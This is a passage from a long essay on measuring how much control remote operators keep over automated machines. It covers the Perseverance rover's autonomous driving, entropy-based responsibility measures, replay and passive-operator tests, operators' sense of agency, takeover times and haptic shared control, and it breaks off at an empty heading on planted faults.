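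News reports repeated the larger figure in October 2026, when Perseverance reached 45.22 kilometers and broke the record for distance driven on another world. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) says that the rover used its navigation system "to assess the terrain ahead" for more than 90 percent of the distance, compared with about 5 percent for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity. That wording is accurate, but assessing the terrain is different from choosing the path. Perseverance had driven about 2.9 kilometers since the December count. Depending on how much of that distance it steered around hazards itself, the share of its total distance in which it could choose its own way would now be between 70 and 77 percent.

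The engineers decide in advance when the rover starts to navigate for itself. JPL's *Perseverance's Sol 200 Auto-Nav Drive* describes a 175-meter drive in 2021. Engineers directed the first 8 meters so that the rover could map the ground around it, and the rover then chose its own path to the destination. They can also mark zones that the rover must not enter, and limit how steeply it may tilt and how much its wheels may slip.

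These limits can force engineers to take over the driving. From March to May 2024, slopes above the 16-degree limit and dense rocks made autonomous driving impossible, and engineers guided the rover by hand for two months. They later reconfigured the software for harder terrain. In December 2024, the ground was so featureless that the rover kept failing to measure its movement from camera images, so engineers changed a different safeguard to require a successful measurement only once every 20 meters. They chose that distance because the rover's design should let it free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 meters without moving.

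Other decisions are moving from people on Earth to the rover. The rover's estimate of its position grows less certain as it drives. According to Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy*, this had limited its longest drive without human help to 699.9 meters over three days. It can now correct the estimate by matching its own pictures to a map made from orbit. When it first made full use of the method, in February 2026, one attempt failed because of a memory error. The next two gave identical positions, and the rover accepted the result without checking with people on Earth.

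AI is also changing the planning done on Earth. For the two AI-planned drives of December 2025, Claude drafted the waypoints, a job usually done by human drivers, who place them no more than 100 meters apart. The drives covered 456 meters, about 1 percent of the rover's total at the time. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers expect the method to halve route-planning time. The engineers will keep their authority only if they still have enough time for reviews like the one that changed Claude's route.

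The choices divide as follows.

| Choice | Lunar assembly system | Perseverance |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | People on Earth | People on Earth |
| Plan | Engineers set the order of the skills | Drivers place the waypoints, or review those an AI has placed |
| Detailed motion | Robot, with late corrections from the operator | Rover, or drivers in unguarded mode |
| Response to sudden trouble | Robot | Rover |
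| What to do after a failure | Operator | Engineers |

### Open and hidden delegation

A rover team delegates more than the operator in *TEAR* does, but it does so openly, so readers have no reason to blame a driver in California if the rover fails to avoid a rock. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*, engineers plan each day's activities, and once the rover starts driving, "it's on its own". Gough (2026) reports in *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* that Maimone, who helps lead the rover's robotic operations, said after the distance record that it had been "making its own decisions about the path".

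A company could truthfully call its robot "teleoperated" while a router like the one in *TEAR* gives most of the driving to a model, even though the word suggests that a person does most of it. *TEAR* reports how much of the driving each does. But a customer or accident investigator who saw only the label might assume that the operator had chosen a motion that came from the model after the router had given it control.

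However, openness alone doesn't give a supervisor control, because people can set a goal without knowing how the machine will pursue it. In 2023 the rover team planned a straight 520-meter route through a field of boulders. Perseverance drove 759 meters, and its navigation system directed much of the extra distance, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars*. The rover was avoiding hazards that satellite images hadn't shown. In *Autonomous systems help NASA's Perseverance do more science on Mars* (2023), a team member says the team has to stay alert, because something in the distance one day may be behind the rover the next.

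An operator watching a robot arm over a half-second link knows much more about its current motion than these engineers know about the rover's. If control required knowing each movement, the operator in *TEAR* would have a stronger claim to it than the engineers, even during the model's turns.

But the rover team can limit what the rover does without predicting its path. A ban on entering a certain zone, for example, applies to every route the rover might choose. The limits most useful against surprises depend on what the rover measures as it moves. On the climb out of Jezero Crater, the engineers expected one slope to be simple because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. But the soil was so loose that drive after drive ended early, even though the team had raised the slip limits. The rover could measure how much its wheels were slipping and stop, which left the engineers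 to choose another route.

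## Measuring the machine's share of control

Engineers could describe the same distance driven by Perseverance as 91 percent or 76 percent autonomous, depending on what they count. The same problem arises in measuring who controls any remotely operated machine. In the fifth check, the assessor uses records of the machine's operation to work out how much of what it did came from the operator, and has to choose a measure before looking at the numbers.

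### One log, four answers

Suppose a remote driver sends a vehicle 100 commands and keeps both hands on the controls throughout. The onboard system carries out 80 of the commands unchanged and alters 20. Eleven of the alterations are minor smoothing, each changing the command by 5 percent of the control's range. The other nine each change the command by 50 percent of the range and prevent a collision. Only one other command matters for safety, and the system carries it out unchanged.

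| Measure | Data it needs | Driver's share |
|---|---|---|
| Time in command: how long the driver's input was driving the vehicle | Control mode and movements of the controls | 100% |
| Commands altered: how many the system changed | Driver's command and executed command | 80% unaltered |
| Size of alteration: how far the system changed the average command | The same, on a common scale | 95% preserved |
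| Consequential moments: who decided the outcome when it was at stake | All of the above, plus the scene and what would have happened otherwise | 10% |

Each figure follows correctly from its definition, so a company could truthfully report that its driver had 95 percent of the control or 10.

Measuring control by time in command gives a second on an empty road the same weight as the second before a crash. This measure also depends on what counts as being in command. *TEAR* could count control steps because only one side drove at a time, but in a blended system both sides may be in command throughout. *SARI* (2022) uses "operating time", the fraction of the total time in which the person gives any input, and adds "opposing time", in which the person and the robot push in opposite directions. Opposing time shows how long they conflict, but not whether the person or the robot prevailed.

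The number of altered commands depends on how often the system sends commands. A one-second intervention counts as one alteration if the system sends one command per second and as 100 if it sends 100 per second.

The measured size of the machine's change to a person's command depends on what the assessor compares. *A Reactive performance-based Shared Control Framework for Assistive Robotic Manipulators* (2023) measures disagreement as the angle between the person's command and the resulting motion, converted to a percentage. This angle is zero if the machine slows the arm to a tenth of the commanded speed without turning it, so the measure misses the change in speed. A fixed blending weight, as in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), doesn't measure the size of the change either, because if the person and the machine give identical commands, blending them changes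 nothing at any weight.

Measuring control by the size of each contribution can also understate the person's part. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), an earlier version of the work by Javdani and colleagues, compares the amount of assistance with the amount of user input over time. In one mode, the robot made most of the motion, moving a fork near all the objects while many users did little. Those users then made the important choice, using the controls to select an object.

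The share of consequential moments that the machine controls comes closest to measuring authority, but someone has to decide which moments count. Choosing them after an accident can introduce bias, so the assessor should set a rule in advance, such as including every moment when a collision is less than 2 seconds away. Even then, the measure doesn't count prevention. A driver who slows down near a school may avoid emergencies that a faster driver would leave to the machine.

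### What the automation leaves unexplained

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure based on entropy rather than on the size of each alteration. Entropy here means uncertainty, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that never varies has an entropy of 0.

human share = uncertainty about the action, given the automation's variables / total uncertainty about the action

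The action is what the combined system finally does, and the automation's variables are everything the automation sensed, inferred and chose. The human share ranges from 0, when these variables fully determine the action, to 1, when knowing them does not help predict it.

Suppose a robot stops at half of all junctions and goes at the other half, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Whether the machine proposes stopping or going, the robot follows the proposal 95 percent of the time. The remaining uncertainty is

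−0.95 × log₂(0.95) − 0.05 × log₂(0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

The human share is therefore about 29 percent. Other rates of agreement give these results:

| Actions that match the machine's proposal | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

An operator who departs from the machine's proposal in only 5 percent of cases has a 29 percent share of control, because someone who knows the proposal still can't tell when the operator will depart from it. Unpredictability raises the score whether or not it is useful. An operator who decides by tossing a coin scores 100 percent, while one who always does the opposite of what the machine proposes scores 0, because the proposal then predicts the action perfectly.

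On delayed links, the formula can also overstate the operator's share of control, because it treats the system as free of internal noise and counts everything unexplained as the human's contribution. If an operator accepts every proposal but random communication faults reverse 5 percent of the actions, the formula still credits the operator with 29 percent of the control. An assessor has to identify those faults separately.

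The measure also averages over all decisions, so routine ones can outweigh the few that matter most. Suppose a vehicle makes 1,000 decisions. In 990 of them the operator freely chooses left or right, and in the other 10 the machine alone makes an emergency stop. The total uncertainty is 1.07 bits, and 0.99 bits remain once the automation's variables are known. The human share is therefore 92 percent, although the machine made every emergency decision. The assessor should calculate the share for consequential decisions separately.

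Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets and leaves the final decision to a person. When the automation was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, an ideal operator's share fell below 20 percent. This calculation used the same values for hits and mistakes for both. The share was the same whether the person had to approve an attack or could only stop it, because the model leaves out time. Over a slow link the difference could be decisive, because if the person's message arrived late, a weapon that needed approval would wait, while one that attacked unless stopped would go ahead.

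### What people contributed and what they felt

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did. In a simplified version of factory quality control, sixty students judged whether rectangles came from a "long" or a "short" group. Each student used two automated aids, one that was right 69 percent of the time and one that was right 87 percent of the time, with 50 practice trials and 50 scored trials for each. A red or green light showed the aid's verdict. For half the students, the two groups of rectangles overlapped more, which made the task harder.

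In a second experiment, 30 students did the harder task with the stronger aid. One version of the aid was set to miss almost no defects, so it also flagged 65 percent of the good items.

| Task | Aid | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Harder | Stronger | 12% | 46% |
| Easier | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | Stronger | 47% | 60% |
| Harder, second experiment | Stronger | 12% | 43% |
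| Harder, second experiment | Stronger, with many false alarms | 73% | 85% |

The predictions assume that people make the best use of the aid, but students with the harder task and the stronger aid overrated themselves and contributed far more than they should have. They would have done better by following the light, so their larger share of control made the results worse.

The students also rated how much they had relied on the aid and on themselves. Across the six conditions, average felt responsibility closely followed average measured responsibility, with a correlation of 0.94. But individual students could still have differed widely from these averages, and the correlation would be just as high if everyone had overestimated by the same amount. The students' opinion of the aid explained their sense of responsibility better than their measured contribution did.

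The students learned from a message after every trial whether they had been correct, which made it easier to assess themselves. Remote operators often get no such message, so their estimates may be much less accurate, as were those of the people who drove a virtual copy of a robot.

Managers can misjudge the operator's part too. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied a dairy where an alert tells the operator that a milk tank is empty and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. Only 0.025 percent of the alerts are false. Even when the operator suspects the tank is full, it is empty 99.8 percent of the time. A needless inspection costs 750 shekels and a wrong flush costs 5,040, so the best policy is to obey every alert. The calculated human share is zero, even though the operator presses the button every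 time.

The researchers asked five employees about a hypothetical flush that ruined 2,000 liters of milk. The control-room operator said the person who pressed the button had little responsibility, while the other four said that person was fully responsible. Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five opinions are only anecdotal. But the four had a point, because the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier and the person who pressed the button could have called to check. An operator who adds nothing on average may still have been able to prevent a particular accident.

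Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept that entropy can't be calculated from a single event and offer two replacements for events in which the person chose the action. One compares the beliefs that the person should have held, given all the evidence, with the beliefs that the machine's information alone and the person's own observations alone would support. The closer those beliefs are to the machine's version, the smaller the human share. The other scores how reasonable the person's action was:

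reasonableness = e^(expected value of the chosen action − expected value of the best action)

The best action scores 1, and the scores of the others depend on the unit of value. At the dairy, when an operator suspects a false alert, inspecting the tank costs about 737 shekels more on average than flushing it. Inspection scores 0.48 if value is measured in thousands of shekels, which seems fairly reasonable, but practically zero if it is measured in single shekels. An investigator who uses this formula therefore has to justify the unit as well as the values.

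### Agreement is not influence

A match between the machine's proposal and the final action doesn't show that the machine caused the action. The operator and the machine may have detected the same obstacle and each chosen the same correct response.

Suppose the robot at the junctions always follows the operator's commands, and the operator decides without seeing the machine's proposals. If the commands and proposals agree 95 percent of the time, the human share is still 29 percent. Swapping the roles in the formula gives the machine a share of 0, because the operator's commands fully determine what the robot does. The other 71 percent is information that the commands and proposals have in common. It would be wrong to read it as the machine's share, because Douer and Meyer define their measure as the human's *unique* contribution.

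If the operator sees the proposal before deciding, an assessor can't tell from a log whether the operator was persuaded or would have done the same anyway. The assessor can find out only by changing something and seeing whether the result changes. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also bases responsibility on what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

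### Replaying the log

An assessor can test the machine's share of control by rebuilding the recorded scene in a simulator and replaying the operator's commands with the assistance switched off. If the vehicle crashes in the replay but didn't in the original run, the assistance prevented the crash. The assessor can also leave the assistance on and change the operator's command, for example from left to right. If the vehicle follows the same path, the operator wasn't choosing it.

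*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) uses a similar comparison to assign blame in systems where an AI passes only some cases to a person. It classes a bad outcome as "inevitable" if it would also have happened with a person deciding every case, and otherwise as "avoidable". The AI and the designer of the rule for calling in the person are held responsible for avoidable outcomes. Blame for the design as a whole depends on how much it raises the probability of a bad outcome, with a minimum of zero. In the log of 100 commands, the onboard system decided the outcome nine times, preventing a collision each time. It would bear no blame in those nine cases, so a test for blame can miss a great deal of control.

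Replay exaggerates the machine's importance because the operator gave the recorded commands while the assistance was on. Suppose the assistance cancels a sideways drift of 1 centimeter per second. Without it, a 10-second replay ends 10 centimeters off course. A live operator would have seen the drift and corrected it.

Delay makes short replays more trustworthy. The recorded commands match what the operator would have sent until the change has had time to reach the operator's screen and a response has had time to come back. In the earlier braking example, that gives 1.3 seconds of valid replay, which is enough to judge many sudden events. For longer replays, a person or a model of a person has to supply the commands.

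*Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) measures how much of an action's effect passes through one agent's later reactions. In a simulation where an AI and a clinician jointly treat a patient with sepsis, the method isolates the clinician's part by changing an early treatment, keeping the AI's later actions as they were, and letting the clinician's actions change as they naturally would. The same method could separate the effect of a remote operator's later corrections from that of the machine's. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) also separates the part of the effect that passes through changes in the patient's condition.

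Removing one side's input at a time can fail to show who had control when either input would have been enough. If the operator and the machine both brake in time, the vehicle would still stop if only one of them had braked, so neither seems to matter. Douer and Meyer describe an older model that handles this case. It assigns a person a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the person's action decisive. Here, removing the machine's braking makes the operator's decisive, and vice versa, so N is 1 and each side's responsibility is one-half.

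### The passive-operator test

In simulation, an assessor can replace the operator with one who does nothing or moves the controls at random. If the results barely change, the operator's motions do not produce them.

Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, tested an AI "copilot" with several simulated pilots. The copilot adds random noise to the pilot's command, then removes noise in steps that move the command toward what an expert might do. The more noise it adds, the less of the original command survives. The pilot had to land a spacecraft on a pad in one task and push a block into the correct one of two zones in the other. The copilot didn't know the destination, and neither did the passive and random pilots, but the other pilots did. Each figure comes from 300 runs.

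| Simulated pilot | Landed, alone | Landed, with copilot | Correct zone, alone | Correct zone, with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0% | 27% | 0% | 41% |
| Random | 0% | 25% | 0% | 16% |
| Laggy, often repeating its last command | 21% | 75% | 42% | 74% |
| Expert | 78% | 79% | 99% | 95% |

With the passive pilot, the copilot pushed the block into one of the zones in 93 percent of runs, but into the correct one in only 41 percent, because it could move the block but couldn't determine which zone was the goal. The laggy pilot did much better, which shows that even poor commands conveyed a good deal about where to go.

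Yoneda and colleagues also tested 17 people, who landed successfully in 2 percent of runs without the copilot and 32 percent with it. The passive pilot landed in 27 percent of its runs, and chance alone would produce a gap at least as big as that between 27 and 32 percent about one time in five. The people crashed or left the area in 61 percent of their assisted runs, against 19 percent for the passive pilot. The comparison is rough, because these were separate experiments whose conditions may have differed, but it suggests that the copilot could have produced most of the improvement in landings with nobody at the controls.

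*Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that when AI assists people who control devices with brain signals, better task scores can hide a loss of user control. It recommends that studies also report when the system acts alone, asks for confirmation or returns control to the user.

Research on those interfaces suggests two refinements. *Operation of a Brain-Computer Interface Walking Simulator* (2012) compared each user with 1,000 simulated runs of random movement. It credited users with "purposeful control" only if they finished within 20 minutes and random movement would produce a result like theirs less than 1 percent of the time. Passing this test shows that the user had some influence, but not how much. In *Continuous Three-Dimensional Control of a Virtual Helicopter*, two people sat still and watched a video while their brain signals steered a separate helicopter that they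 couldn't see. An idle person still produces signals, just as a hand resting on a joystick drifts, so a perfectly still simulated operator may be too simple a comparison.

The passive test can also exaggerate the machine's role. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot takes full control when the user releases the controls. Testing that system with a passive operator would show what the robot does alone, but not how much it influences someone who is steering. A better test would replay the commands of a competent operator who was pursuing a different goal. It should also include runs in which the machine is wrong, because an operator whose main job is to catch rare errors will seem unnecessary if none occur.

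### What to record, and how many events to collect

All these methods depend on records from both ends of the link.

| Record | Where | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Every movement of the controls | Operator's end | Separates the operator's input from what the software sent |
| Every image shown, with the time the camera captured it | Operator's end | Establishes what the operator could have known |
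| A number for each command, with the times it left and arrived | Both ends | Reveals delay, loss and commands out of order |
| The machine's own proposal, even when unused | Machine's end | Allows calculation of the human share |
| The executed command, the mode or blending weight, and the measured motion | Machine's end | Shows who altered what, and whether the machine obeyed |
| Sensor data, software version and the seeds of any random choices | Machine's end | Makes replay possible |

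*TEAR* estimated delay from the timing of commands at the robot, and command loss from gaps in the sequence. It doubled the one-way delay to get the round-trip delay, which is accurate only if the delay is the same in both directions. Timestamps at both ends avoid that assumption, but only if the clocks agree. If the operator's clock is 50 milliseconds ahead, the measured delay is 50 milliseconds too short for commands and 50 milliseconds too long for images. These errors cancel in the round trip, so the total can look right even when the log puts the operator's and robot's actions in the wrong order.

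Studying rare events takes far more operation than most experiments provide. If a consequential event happens on one trip in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 trips to have a 95 percent chance of recording at least one. Estimates of the share based on only a few events are also very uncertain. In the log of 100 commands, the driver decided one of 10 consequential moments, which is compatible with a true share of 2 to 40 percent. Estimating the share to within 10 percentage points can take about 100 independent events, or 100,000 trips at a rate of one event per 1,000 trips. At the dairy, where a false alert occurs about once a month, recording 100 false alerts would take more than eight years.

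An assessor can collect events faster by staging emergencies in a simulator or on a test track, but operators who expect trouble will probably respond sooner than they would on an ordinary day. An assessor can also replay each recorded emergency under many conditions, but this doesn't make up for having recorded only a few kinds.

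## Whether the operator notices and can overrule the machine

A log can show that the onboard system chose a motion, but not whether the operator could have prevented it. In the sixth check, the assessor determines whether the operator would notice a wrong action and could reverse it before it did harm. Asking operators whether they feel in control is the easiest method, but several experiments show why it isn't enough.

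### What a feeling of control is worth

Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had 17 students steer a moving dot into a square on a screen. Each press of the left or right key turned the dot by 10 degrees after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the 60 trials, the computer carried out every command. In the other half, whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the square, the computer ignored any command that would turn it away. The researchers didn't tell the students about this help, only that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control. After each trial, the students rated how much control they had felt.

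| Delay | Key presses ignored in trials with help | Felt control with help, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | No detectable difference |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Higher |

Only one student noticed that many commands had no effect on the dot. At the two delays where the help made students faster, it also made them feel more in control. In a statistical model, their better performance accounted for the whole increase. At a delay of 100 milliseconds, almost a third of their key presses had no effect, but they felt no less in control.

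The computer ignored the commands that a student would have needed to overrule it. If it had been aiming for the wrong square, a student could not have steered the dot away once it was on course. The students arguably judged correctly, because the dot went where they wanted it to go, but they would have discovered that they could not overrule the computer only by trying to go somewhere else, which the task gave them no reason to do.

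Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, tested help that people could feel. In Munich, 22 people moved a handle to one of three targets while the cursor on their screen lagged by 300 to 700 milliseconds. A motor briefly pushed the handle toward the correct target or a wrong one, or did not push it at all.

| Push from the motor | Person's share of the force moving the handle | Felt control, from 0 to 1 |
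|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.76 |
| Toward the correct target | 77.4% | 0.68 |
| Toward a wrong target | 80.3% | 0.56 |

People contributed slightly less with the helpful push than with the wrong one, but they reported feeling more in control. The difference in reported control fell just short of statistical significance, and people felt most in control with no push at all. These results suggest that felt control depends on whether the machine pushes in the direction the person wants, as well as on how much the person contributes.

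Other experiments found that automation makes people feel less in control. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012), 13 people supervised a simulated aircraft that had to avoid other traffic. In the least automated mode, the person chose a new heading, set it and pressed a button to engage it. In the other three modes, automation took over these steps one by one, until the person only watched. People felt less responsible for the maneuver with each step it took over.

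Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm to a can with a joystick while software blended in its own choice of direction. As the blending weight β rose from 0 to 1, the arm tended to take shorter paths, but people felt less in control. With the dot, by contrast, people felt more in control when performance was better.

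These results fit together if people judge their control both by whether each command does what they expect and by whether they are achieving their goal. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) reviews evidence for both. When commands are easy to compare with their effects, as when someone pushes a joystick right and sees the arm go left, or watches an autopilot choose the heading, automation makes people feel less in control. When a delay makes that comparison hard, people rely more on results, so help that improves the results makes them feel more in control.

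The dot experiment supports this explanation because the help made participants feel more in control only at the longer delays. The comparison across the four experiments is weaker evidence because they also differed in their tasks and in what participants knew about the automation. Knowing about the help may not correct the feeling. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier computer-game experiment in which people's sense of control followed their scores even when they knew that much of the improvement was not their own doing. An operator's report of being in control is therefore least reliable when the link is slow and the assistance is good and unobtrusive, and designers of delayed systems try to build that kind of assistance.

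Some researchers use a less direct measure called intentional binding. People tend to judge the time between their own action and its result as shorter than it was, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker feeling of control. In the aircraft simulation, people's estimates closely followed their ratings. But automation affected the estimates when the result came after 1.5 or 2.25 seconds and not after 0.75 seconds, while in Munich the push affected them at 300 and 500 milliseconds and not at 700. The measure is hard to use on a link whose delay varies because it works at different delays in different tasks, and it captures only the feeling of control.

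### Noticing that something is wrong

Over-reliance means that the operator lets automation continue when they should step in. *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li, 2023) studied this in 13 people who used camera views to sort objects with a remote robot arm. In the shared mode, the person moved the arm close to each object or box, and the software did the grasping and placing. In the supervisory mode, the software did everything unless the person stepped in to correct it. The software made no errors in the first experiment.

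| Average | Direct control | Shared control | Supervisory control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 116 s | 83 s | 44 s |
| Time looking at the relevant parts of the screen | 71% | 63% | 48% |
| Physical engagement, judged from arm posture | 76% | 82% | 19% |

In a second experiment, the researchers put one to three errors into each six-action task, such as the robot picking up the wrong object or missing its grasp. Twelve of the 13 participants said they would want supervisory control if errors were occasional. If errors were frequent, five would still want it and five would want direct control. One participant explained, "I can focus on other duties even if the robot is unreliable".

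This preference was reasonable for the task. People failed in 7 of 78 supervisory trials and 5 of 78 shared ones, so they usually caught the errors. Waiting a few seconds to correct an error did no harm. They also had good reason to look for errors, because every trial contained at least one. The same drop in attention would matter much more if errors were rare and the operator had only 2 seconds to respond.

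In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnel networks and could redirect it once in each. Everyone saw the same recording until they stepped in. In three of the networks, the robot got stuck. In the other, its error was harder to see, because it kept moving but chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few people caught this error.

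A stuck robot is easy to spot, but one driving smoothly in the wrong direction looks fine unless the operator remembers where it has been. Noticing the mistake takes what researchers call situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Delay and poor video make this awareness harder for remote operators to maintain, as *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) notes for remote driving.

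Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 and experts at 6.8, but the robot did not explore a significantly larger area after a novice intervened than it did alone. The ratings came from only 19 people. The analysis also seems to have treated each person's four runs as if they came from different people, so the differences between novices and experts are less certain than reported.

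Even operators who watch closely may fail to correct the machine. Wen, Kuroki and Asama describe an automated driving experiment in which reminders kept people's hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but people still failed to prevent a crash. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) reports another experiment, in which the automation switched off without warning and 75 percent of participants could not keep the car in its lane. Researchers call a failure with no alert a silent failure. The operator has to detect it from the machine's behavior, which may look normal until shortly before harm occurs.

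### The time needed to take over

Takeover time is how long a person needs to resume control after the automation gives an alert. In the studies of drivers reviewed in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Takeover time depends heavily on the driver, the traffic and what the driver was doing beforehand, so a figure from one setting can't safely be used in another.

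These drivers were inside the car, so their times include no link delay. If the operator in the earlier braking example took 2.72 seconds to respond instead of 1.0, the vehicle would travel about 30 meters before it began to brake, instead of 13. In a silent failure, the operator would also need time to notice the problem, so the vehicle would travel farther.

An operator can also respond quickly but badly. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) warns that a design may shorten reaction time and still cause abrupt braking. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with better situation awareness looked up and switched modes sooner, but awareness did little to help explain how long the whole takeover took. An assessor should therefore time the first *correct* action, because touching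 the controls changes nothing by itself.

*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) measures the time from when the operator learns of a failure until someone resolves it. This is a sensible way to compare methods of assigning repairs, but it leaves out the time before anyone knows there is a failure.

### Several machines at once

Automation is often worth its cost because it lets one person look after several machines. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) gave 23 people one to four simulated vehicles to guide through road works. All the requests for guidance arrived at once, and participants had two minutes to handle them. Depending on the trial, they drew a path with the mouse, placed a series of points, or picked one of the paths the software suggested.

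With more vehicles, participants missed more requests and left stopped vehicles waiting longer. Their average workload score rose from 5.5 with one vehicle to 9.5 with four, on a 20-point scale. The quality of their guidance declined less, with a measure of how far each vehicle strayed from the center of its lane about 25 percent higher with four vehicles than with one. The main problem with adding vehicles was that some went unattended for a while.

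Participants coped best when they picked from suggested paths, and they ranked that method first. It also left them the least to decide, since they had at most three paths to choose from and only two inside the road works. An operator can therefore look after more vehicles by deciding less about each one. Any company deciding how many robotaxis to assign to each operator will face this trade-off.

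The experiment favored the operators because it simulated no link delay and every vehicle that needed help requested it. Operators could display two vehicles at once but guide only one. If a third vehicle had made an error without requesting help, they would have had little chance of seeing it.

### Showing the plan and pushing back

Supporters of automation can reply that these are failures of interface design. If operators could see where the machine was about to go, or feel its corrections in their hands, they would have a chance to intervene before anything went wrong.

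In haptic shared control, the operator and the onboard system both apply force to the same physical control, so the operator feels each correction and can push against it. In *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022), each trial ended with a silent failure in which the automation stopped tracking the car ahead. Under full automation, 5 of 24 drivers crashed. With haptic shared control, the gap to the car ahead sometimes shrank after the failure but never came close to zero.

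Hofland's master's thesis, *Evaluating trading and sharing control for constraint motion tasks* (2018), found a similar advantage in teleoperation. Twelve people opened a drawer with a simulated remote arm. In traded control, the arm followed its own plan until the person pressed the space bar to take over. In haptic shared control, the person moved the arm while the software nudged the hand controller toward the planned path. The plan was correct in half the trials and off by 4 centimeters in the rest, enough to make the arm fail unless the person intervened.

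| Average | Direct control (no plan) | Haptic shared control | Traded control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, correct plan | 6.7 s | 4.8 s | 4.8 s |
| Time, wrong plan | 6.7 s | 6.2 s | 9.3 s |
| Contact with the tabletop, wrong plan | 0.29 s | 0.35 s | 1.39 s |
| Peak force near the handle, correct plan | 61 N | 65 N | 20 N |

When the plan was wrong, the arm was in contact with the tabletop for four times as long under traded control as under haptic shared control. Hofland concludes that people who were only watching had trouble recognizing the collision. The difference could be larger with a real robot, which would keep moving or pressing during each handover, while the simulator froze the scene. But when the plan was correct, the arm working alone was much gentler than any human operator. The better arrangement therefore depends on how often the plan is wrong and how much harm a late correction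 would do.

The strength of the guidance determines whether the operator can overrule it. Hofland's software pushed with 1 newton for each centimeter the arm was from the planned path, up to 10 newtons. Holding the arm 4 centimeters from a wrong path therefore took about 4 newtons, roughly the weight of a 400-gram object, which is easy to feel and resist. When the guidance was stiffer in a pilot study, people fought against it.

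None of this happened over a slow link. Delayed forces tend to destabilize control. Hofland suggests that delay and limited bandwidth may explain why teams in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US competition for disaster-response robots, didn't explore haptic sharing. A local model like those described earlier could supply the forces without delay, but they might not match what the robot was doing. Haptic control also ties each operator to one machine, so it saves much less labor than automation was supposed to.

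A visual display has no such stability problem. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites an experiment in which projecting a car's planned path onto the windshield improved drivers' responses to silent failures. But displaying the plan helps only if the operator knows enough to recognize a bad one. The map in the tunnel experiment also showed the robot's planned route, and most people still failed to notice the wrong turn.

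Most people in that experiment wanted the robot to ask for help. Asking for help would work when the software can detect the problem, such as when the robot hasn't moved for 10 seconds. It wouldn't have helped with the wrong turn, because the software had chosen that turn as the best route.

Interfaces can also signal assistance as it happens. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), the operator's handle gives a tactile signal when the robot intervenes. The experiment compared different kinds of assistance, so it can't isolate the signal's effect. Such signals could be valuable because small changes in the machine's influence are hard to detect. When Collier and colleagues asked people to compare the assistance in two grasps, most noticed a difference in β of at least 0.2 but judged the assistance equal when β differed by 0.1. Participants were watching for a change, and the experiment added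 no delay.

Telling operators that the machine is helping may make them feel less in control, as visible automation did in the aircraft simulation. Designers who judge a system by operators' ratings therefore have a reason to hide the help. Wen and colleagues suggest that automation would probably strengthen the sense of agency if it improved performance "without the operator's awareness". Hidden help might make a game more enjoyable, but an operator who is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes needs an accurate impression of its influence, even if that is less pleasant.

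Another option is to let operators set the machine's influence themselves. Collier and colleagues gave people a dial for β, which started each trial at 0.5. People left the dial alone during two-thirds of the 192 trials, and the average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54 percent of them. Some may have preferred that value, but a designer who offers such a dial should expect the starting value to determine β much of the time.

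### Testing with planted faults

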